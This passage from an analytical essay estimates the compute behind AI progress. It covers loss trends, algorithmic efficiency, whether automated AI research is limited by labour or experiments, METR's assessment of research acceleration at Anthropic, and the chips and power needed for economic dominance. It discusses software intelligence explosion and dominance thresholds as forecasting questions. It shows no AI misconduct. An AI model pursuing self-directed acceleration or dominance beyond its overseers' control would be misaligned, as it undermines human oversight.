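Measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration in loss as four to ten times, and reports that researchers disagree about why capability has not kept pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's later hypothesis that models may differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, so a model could become much better at single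 predictions without gaining as much from a long chain of reasoning.

Anthropic's figures show a smaller change. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, released in the autumn of 2026, or roughly 0.025 a year. Unreleased models improved faster, from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, but three months is a short period. The two companies test on different text, so only the trends are comparable.

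Loss also doesn't measure the improvement from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic considers these results a reason not to limit AI development by loss alone. They also show that a developer can make a model much more capable without a better pretraining run, although reinforcement learning also takes computation.

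Gains of that size may come only once. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist traces the acceleration to OpenAI's first reasoning models. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this is because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, the sixfold rate includes a boost from a single invention, and the long-run rate could be closer to threefold.

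### Are there twelve more orders of magnitude?

In March 2025, Forethought estimated that software could improve by about twelve orders of magnitude from the level of a future model, "GPT-6". Forethought assumed that this model would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, and would therefore take 10^29 FLOP to train, 100,000 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. If each of the model's computations were about as useful as one of the brain's, software could still improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

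Forethought then argues that a machine could learn much more efficiently than a person. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them nothing. Their brains have to work within biological constraints, and they can share what they know only through language. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate these further gains at four to ten orders of magnitude. Adding them to the first five orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

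OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-6, but the figure is very probably far below 10^29 FLOP. That much would have taken more than 3 million H100s running at full speed for a year, and it is a thousand times what Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

If the starting point is 10^26 FLOP, the gap to a human lifetime shrinks from five orders of magnitude to two, and the total becomes 6 to 12 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 9. Forethought's ceiling was not necessarily too high. If the models of 2026 are as capable as Forethought expected GPT-6 to be, better software has already produced three of the missing orders of magnitude in less than two years. If they are less capable, as Epoch's tests of real work might suggest, some of those gains are still to come.

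The improvement beyond the brain is the largest part of the estimate and the least certain. Twelve orders of magnitude below 10^29 is 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 does in 100 seconds. The formula for training compute implies that this would train a model with 10 billion parameters on only 1.7 million tokens, about as many as fifteen novels contain. An expert needs to know more facts than fifteen novels hold. A different algorithm might need fewer operations per token, but it would still have to take in that knowledge.

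The estimate is easier to believe as a claim about what better software could add to a large computer. With a trillionfold gain in effective compute, a large data centre could train a model as capable as one that would take a trillion times more computing to train with today's methods. The same gain would not necessarily let anyone train a present-day model with a trillionth of the computing.

Evidence about past algorithms supports this distinction. Earlier work had found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain, but their small experiments and other published results accounted for less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older networks grows with training compute. Progress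 for small models had been much slower than people thought.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms weaken the case for rapid progress through software alone, with a fixed stock of chips. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. He thinks the problem is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing doesn't grow enough in that time to distort the result.

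His answer is reasonable for a company that keeps its data centres. It is weaker support for the idea that small training runs will catch up, because a developer with little computing would not get the full benefit of techniques that work best at large scale.

Others doubt that machines can learn much more efficiently than brains. Cannell, for example, thinks evolution has probably brought the brain's learning methods near their limits. In that case, better software might cut training compute by only two orders of magnitude, from 10^26 FLOP to the estimated 10^24 FLOP a brain performs in a human lifetime, or not at all if the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s.

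### Could one graphics card train it?

Byrnes expects a much larger fall, and a sudden one. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that a new kind of algorithm will need a thousandth of the training compute used by the language models of 2022. Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 could do in a year.

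His argument starts from the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He believes that they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. That algorithm lets people learn to farm, write software and build rockets, though they did not evolve to do any of these. He thinks that language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that developers make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

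The claim about a single card depends on how much computation the brain does. At Byrnes's 10^13 FLOP/s, the card could simulate a brain at eight times human speed and complete 30 years of learning in just under four years. If his further guess of a hundredfold saving is right, it would need about two weeks. At one brain-equivalent, it would need almost 400 years. Cannell objected that a card's memory may be too slow for it to use its full arithmetic speed on a single mind.

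An AI that learns quickly could read faster than a person, but it could not speed up a chemistry experiment or a negotiation. It would have to learn from text, recordings or simulations instead, and human learning doesn't prove that these would be enough.

Byrnes answers several objections. One, which he associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but gives examples of simple ideas that people overlooked for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. He also argues that a problem can resist everyone for decades and still have an elegant solution, and cites the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize.

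The Riemann hypothesis resisted mathematicians for 167 years, as Byrnes says, but AI has since solved it, so the example now supports his case less well. He wrote that language models would never become superintelligent, and his test of general ability was whether an AI could found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. The proof doesn't settle whether language models could pass that test. But they have gone further than most sceptics of 2025 expected, which makes it less likely that they are missing something essential.

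Language models may also reach superhuman ability before anyone finds the new algorithm, or find it themselves. Byrnes expects them to be no more than useful research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. He says he would not much mind being wrong, because he is concerned with what happens once the algorithm exists. But it would make a large difference to the amount of computing involved. If millions of copies of a language model had to search for the algorithm, only a company with large data centres could discover it, even if others could then use it with little computing.

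Byrnes supports his prediction by noting that algorithms improve with computing at different rates, as transformers and older networks do. But the transformer is a weak precedent, because its advantage is greatest in large training runs, while his prediction requires an algorithm with an enormous advantage on a single card. The only known example is the brain. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex learns, but the simulations built on them are still toy models. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind is 5 to 25 years away.

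## Does automating AI research need more thinking or more experiments?

AI researchers propose new ways to build and train models, and most of their ideas don't work. To find the ones that do, they train models with and without each change and compare the results. A developer that replaced all its researchers with software would need computing power both to run that software and to run these experiments.

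Experiments can take far more computation than the thinking behind them. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, a researcher who thinks for 2,000 hours a year does 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a single training run of 10^26 FLOP takes as much computation as 14,000 years of that researcher's thinking. Developers test most ideas on much smaller models, but even a test that uses a thousandth of the computation equals 14 researcher-years. If a mind needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the large run equals only 140 researcher-years.

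*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. AI labour is starting to use a larger share. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

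### How labour and research compute combine

How much a developer gains from extra researchers depends on whether they can make up for a shortage of chips. Much of the current debate uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. Ten times the labour with the same research compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the progress. Ten times the compute with the same labour gives 2.8 times the progress, and ten times both gives ten times the progress. To double progress without more compute, a developer would need 3.5 times the labour.

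The exponents are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its money as productively as possible, it will spend on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the labour exponent is therefore about a third, ten times the labour would give only about 2.2 times the progress.

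In Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps, though by less and less. Sceptics of rapid self-improvement think labour is a much poorer substitute for experiments than the formula implies. If each idea needs its own test and the chips can run a thousand tests a year, a million ideas help little more than a thousand, unless the researchers can tell in advance which are best.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily one input can replace the other. If L and C are labour and research compute relative to their present levels, the general formula is

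progress = [0.55 × L^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.45 × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Greenblatt's formula is the case where σ equals 1. The table shows how much faster progress becomes if labour grows while research compute stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 12.6 | No limit |
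| 2.58 | 5.1 | 41 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, limited compute caps progress no matter how many automated researchers a developer can run. If σ is 0.5, increasing labour 100-fold achieves hardly more than increasing it 10-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as

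dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the research effort from the formula above, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past improvements affect the difficulty of finding more, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. Once AI can do all the labour, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A.

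If σ is above 1, improvement explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, labour counts for only part of the effort, so φ + 0.55λ must exceed 1. With φ at 0.3 and λ at 0.8, for instance, the sums are 1.1 and 0.74, so improvement explodes in the first case but not the second. If σ is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

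### What developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought a lot more compute per researcher. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

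But companies were also training larger models, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw FLOP. Each of these experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, because their size grew faster than the price of computing fell. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

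The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and most lack figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which matters most for the estimate near zero. OpenAI's 90 per cent figure implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs, though the two sources may define training differently.

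A developer could settle much of this by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note the expense. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also calls for tests, because experts disagree widely about whether compute would stop the feedback loop.

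### Is AI already speeding up research at Anthropic?

Until late 2026, outsiders knew little about how much AI was accelerating research inside a leading company. Anthropic then let METR staff study its internal data for eleven weeks and interview about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on well-specified tasks, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

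The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

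METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed in late 2025. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), one researcher said that hiring was probably the largest of these. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more.

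Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence against a shortage of compute for experiments, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

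Even so, the assessment changed some expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that models improve through both better software and larger training runs. If each used to contribute half of all progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a software speed-up of two to three times. Assuming that labour and research compute matter equally, she squares this range to get a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

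Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### How much of the credit belongs to research compute?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a sensible company whose researchers became more productive would buy them more compute, since extra ideas are of little use without tests.

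If AI triples the researchers' output and the company triples research compute to match, progress triples in Greenblatt's formula. The extra labour multiplies progress by 3^0.55, or 1.8, and the extra compute multiplies it by 3^0.45, or 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain and compute for 45 per cent. If the same split holds for the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, AI's own labour accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration and research compute for 36 per cent.

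Tadepalli's argument relies on what a well-run company would do, not on figures for Anthropic's research compute. It also assumes that extra computing costs no more than what a company already has, but Anthropic would have to find more chips in a tight market or take them from paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, says that AI would deserve METR's full 80 per cent only if the cost of extra computing rose 2.5-fold with each doubling.

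METR's figure could also be right if Anthropic was slow to add computing. If AI multiplied labour tenfold, the figure would require research compute to have no more than doubled beyond its previous trend. Tadepalli thinks a company that watches its chip use closely is very unlikely to have responded so slowly. One researcher METR interviewed said they were now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code.

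Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This doesn't settle whether automating AI research needs more thinking or more experiments, because the total includes the chips that serve customers, and research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

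The disagreement is partly about how much of the gain to credit to AI. If the company bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, METR could reasonably credit AI with all of it. The distinction matters if the supply of chips stops growing, because progress in the example above would then be 1.8 times as fast, not three times. Tadepalli's argument also lowers Cotra's estimate, which assumes that research compute did not accelerate. If compute kept pace with labour, AI would have needed to speed up the researchers only two- or threefold.

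### Can better judgement replace experiments?

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI has this skill, which researchers call taste, on eight open-ended problems from AI research. The AI designs an experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next, while a separate coding agent does all the programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 H100-hours. Twenty-four experts attempted the same problems, with at least two on each, and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

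Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In Greenblatt's formula, making every experiment 2.3 times as useful speeds up progress by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.5. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all and compute is the bottleneck, the factor is the full 2.3. Good research taste therefore helps most where compute is scarcest, and it weakens the claim that a fixed stock of chips sets a fixed limit on research. The same is true in Whitfill and Wu's model, which assumes that researchers' ability to predict large training runs from small ones stays constant.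 An AI that was better at this could get more from the same chips.

An important limit of *TasteVal* is that the models didn't choose which problems to work on, a choice that may matter more than the design of individual experiments. The quality of their final results also hasn't jumped recently, and doubles only about every 15 months. The experiments were small, too. Forty H100-hours is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a 700,000th of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

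### Ideas that work only at large scale

Some improvements hardly show up in small experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs to relate the words in a text to one another. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It became important once models were much larger. An automated laboratory that could run only small tests might discard such an idea.

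These algorithms also complicate forecasts based on past progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from applying a handful of them in ever larger training runs, and that much of the rest may come from better data. Hans Gundlach and colleagues similarly traced most past gains to the transformer. During a software-only explosion, the stock of chips would stay almost fixed, so old ideas would stop gaining value from larger runs.

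Davidson answers these arguments by working out how large the error is. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on the ratio

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, the company would conclude that its algorithms had become 3.3 times as efficient. To find the gain without a larger training run, it would need to train a model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient.

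Davidson's numbers are invented, and he expects the real effect to be small, but even a small correction could matter. If research inputs tripled over the same year, r would fall from ln 3.3 / ln 3 ≈ 1.1 to ln 2.5 / ln 3 ≈ 0.8, and the forecast would change from an explosion to growth that fades. Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison at constant compute, which would show how large the real correction is.

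### How close is the research threshold?

Leading companies probably already have enough computing power to run the artificial researchers. If an H100 costs three times the 75 cents an hour calculated earlier, a tenth of Anthropic's spending on computing would pay for about 200,000 H100s all year. Those could run 200,000 minds at one brain-equivalent each. If each mind needed 10^17 FLOP/s, they could run 2,000, which is still a large research staff.

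The companies lack software that can do the whole job. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions. Work that AI can't do may hold back the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. Making AI cheaper to run doesn't remove that obstacle, but enabling it to do more of the tasks does.

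Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar obstacle that could end an acceleration soon after it starts. If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can't improve, eliminating the other half would only double efficiency. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as making existing programs run faster, and least with new model designs.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold below full automation. It is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may meet this threshold very soon, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

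A higher threshold is the point where AI can keep accelerating its own progress without more chips or human staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those seven points have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive per point. They estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived has been around 9 per cent per point, so seven points make research only about 1.9 times as productive. By this estimate, AI speeds up research, but the effect would fade without more people or chips.

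But the margin is narrow. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so r equals 1. If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, as some estimates suggest, r would be 1.6 and the required gain would fall to about 9 per cent per point, almost exactly the current estimate. Research inputs have probably grown faster lately too, though, which would raise the requirement again. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

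The research threshold therefore seems to be close to the computing power the largest laboratories already own, many orders of magnitude below any physical limit. How far automated research would then go depends much more on the supply of experiments. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If labour can't replace experiments, research could speed up only as fast as chip factories and power stations allow, apart from gains in research taste. Larger models would slow it further by making each experiment use more computing power. But if developers can stay at the frontier with training runs of 10^26 FLOP, as Kaplan thinks possible, most of the new chips could run more experiments.

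## How much computing would economic dominance need?

To dominate the economy, the owner of an AI would have to produce over half of world output. Fast growth alone would not be enough, because if AI made the world ten times richer but thousands of firms shared the gains, none of them would be dominant. Suppose one owner starts with 1 per cent of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. The owner would produce more than everyone else combined after about 20 years if its output grew by 30 per cent a year, or after about seven if its output doubled every year.

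The threshold for economic dominance is probably the highest of the three, because an economy needs billions of minds working at once. A research programme can succeed with a few good ideas, and a takeover might need only one good plan, but somebody has to handle every insurance claim, lesson and delivery. If each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers thinks for 2,000 hours a year at one brain-equivalent (10^15 FLOP/s), together they do about 2.5 × 10^31 FLOP a year. That is 200,000 times the middle estimate for all the work of the Manhattan Project's researchers.

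### How many minds existing chips could run

About 16 million H100-equivalents of AI chips were running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but buyers need time to install them. The estimate assumes installation takes three months. If it takes six, only 12 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of the group's research, reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold over the most recent year. At that rate, about 40 million would be running at the end of 2026.

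The table divides this capacity by different estimates of the computing needed for one human mind. The last column assumes that software runs around the clock, which equals the working hours of about four people.

| FLOP/s per mind | Minds, end of 2025 | Minds, end of 2026 | Human workers with the same total hours, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 billion | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| 10^15 | 16 million | 40 million | 160 million |
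| 10^17 | 160,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |

If the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power is right, existing chips could already do more mental work than the whole human workforce. On the middle estimate, they are equivalent to about 5 per cent of the world's workers, and on the highest, they could replace the workers of one large city.

These counts use an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates chips by their 8-bit speed, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100. The counts would double if 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough for thinking. However, they assume that every chip runs at its peak speed, which chips rarely do.

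No single owner controls more than a fraction of this capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the largest user among AI developers, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had almost as many, and Anthropic had about 1.2 million. If each mind needed one brain-equivalent of computing, OpenAI's share could work as many hours as 7 million people, or 0.2 per cent of the world's workers.

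If rivals also have artificial workers, dominance depends on having a large amount of computing and a larger share of the world's total than they have. Shares can change quickly. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with 20 per cent of world capacity between them. If their computing quadruples every year while the world's triples, they have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

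### Counting tokens instead of brains

Another way to count artificial workers is to estimate how many copies of a real model the chips can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) did so for 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and that each user received at least 35 tokens a second. It calculated the limits set by arithmetic and memory, then corrected them using 111 measured runs of an almost identical model.

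Dividing their totals by 35 gives the number of copies that could work simultaneously.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second, all chips | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips are equivalent to about 8 million H100s, so the brain-based method would give an estimate of about 8 million minds. The token method's estimate is 2 to 70 times as high.

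The methods differ because a copy of Kimi K2.6 does far less arithmetic than a brain is thought to do. It uses 32 billion parameters for each token and needs two operations for each parameter, so at 35 tokens a second it needs

2 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 35 ≈ 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

This is about 1/450 of a brain-equivalent. If nothing else mattered, the chips could run billions of copies.

Memory is the main reason they can't. For every token it writes, the model reads the KV cache, which stores data about all the text so far. A rack of 72 chips can fetch the model's weights once and use them for hundreds of users, but it has to fetch each user's cache separately. Each cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 16 times as much for 128,000. Relating the tokens to one another also takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. Together, the extra memory traffic and arithmetic cut the number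 of copies 40-fold between the first row and the last.

The last row is probably the best guide to the number of artificial employees, because long projects require keeping a lot in mind. Its 14 million copies are close to the 8 million from the brain-based method, but only by coincidence, since the 8 million are minds that nobody knows how to build and the 14 million are copies of a model that can't do most jobs. Each copy writes about 1,500 words a minute, so it may do the work of several people on a task within its abilities.

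A third count is based on how much AI companies' employees actually use. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which Epoch AI equates to 25 million Kimi K2.6 output tokens. Meta's employees averaged about 1 million tokens each a day. In the table's middle case, the Blackwell chips could supply 20 million people at Apple's limit or 520 million at Meta's average. But these employees still do their own jobs with AI's help, and replacing them would presumably take more tokens.

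The Apple figures also imply a price of about $12 per million tokens written, including the cost of the text the model reads, so one copy working continuously costs about $1.50 an hour. A copy of Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, costs about $7.60 an hour. A billion copies of the cheaper model would cost $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of world output.

The number of copies has probably grown faster than the number of brain-equivalents since then. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

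### What a billion minds would take

To match the working hours of all 3.5 billion human workers, an owner would need almost 900 million artificial minds working around the clock. A billion minds, at one brain-equivalent (10^15 FLOP/s) each, would need 10^24 FLOP/s. Leading chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers, so running a billion minds on them would take about 100 gigawatts.

This much power is large but not absurd. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. It attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI, according to Asianet Newsable's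 *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That would give AI about 44 gigawatts more than in 2025, less than half of what the billion minds need.

The figure of 100 gigawatts covers only the chips. Servers and networking raise it to about 174 gigawatts, based on the ratio in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and cooling adds another 20 to 50 per cent. Most existing data centres also have older chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment in the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and provides 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.3 × 10^12 operations per joule, less than a quarter of the efficiency of the best chips alone.

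| Hardware | 8-bit operations per joule | Power for a billion minds |
|---|---|---|
| Best chips of 2026, chips alone | 10^13 | 100 GW |
| The same chips with servers and networking | 5.7 × 10^12 | 174 GW |
| Equipment like that of Colossus 2 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 430 GW |
| Chips at the estimated CMOS limit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 0.8 GW |
| Chips at Forethought's Landauer bound | 3 × 10^19 | 33 kW |

Running a billion minds on equipment like that of Colossus 2 would take more electricity, including cooling, than the United States generates. At the Landauer bound, they would use about as much as 26 American homes. The laws of physics therefore allow an artificial workforce of this size, and even ordinary chips could in theory run it on the output of one power station.

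An owner would run short of other things much sooner. Running the billion minds would take 500 million H100-equivalents if 8-bit arithmetic is enough, and a billion if it isn't. That is 12 to 25 times the likely stock at the end of 2026. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that size in about three years.

But growth at that rate requires ever more money. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that price, the billion minds would cost $6.6 trillion with the best chips of 2026 and $16 trillion with equipment like that of Colossus 2. World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that five large American technology companies would start investing more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter of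 2026, so they would need more money from lenders and shareholders.

Epoch AI argues that the leading developers will soon have taken over the computing that others now hold. After that, they could keep quadrupling their capacity every year only if world investment more than doubled every year, which would require AI to greatly accelerate economic growth. A developer might therefore need some of the growth that dominance is supposed to bring before it could afford the machines.

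That growth could come quickly if artificial workers were as good as human ones. Based on the cost and efficiency of Colossus 2, one H100-equivalent takes about $32,000 to install. It could run one artificial worker for as many hours as four people work, and the average person's work produces about $33,000 a year. On these figures, the machine would pay for itself in three months, so it would be easy to borrow money to buy more.

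Money can't immediately buy more chips or grid connections, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor into one unit. The factories that make the processors had capacity to spare. The IEA also says that shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment limit data centres, as do delays in connecting to the grid. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and the agency expects they won't build them all.

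Demand for computing already seems to be outrunning supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. The demand figures come from rough proxies, and better software could ease the shortage by letting smaller models do much of the work. But as long as the shortage lasts, anyone who wants a billion artificial workers has to outbid buyers who want only a few for the computing to run them.

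How close these constraints are depends on how much computing a brain is estimated to do. If a mind needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, a billion minds would need 2 to 4 gigawatts of equipment, and OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If a mind needs 10^17 FLOP/s, a billion would need 17,000 to 43,000 gigawatts, which is about equal to or more than humanity's total energy use today. An owner would then have to wait for much better chips, so the remaining room for improvement in CMOS would matter a great deal. At the CMOS limit, the chips for a billion such minds would need 83 gigawatts.

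### Work that AI can't do

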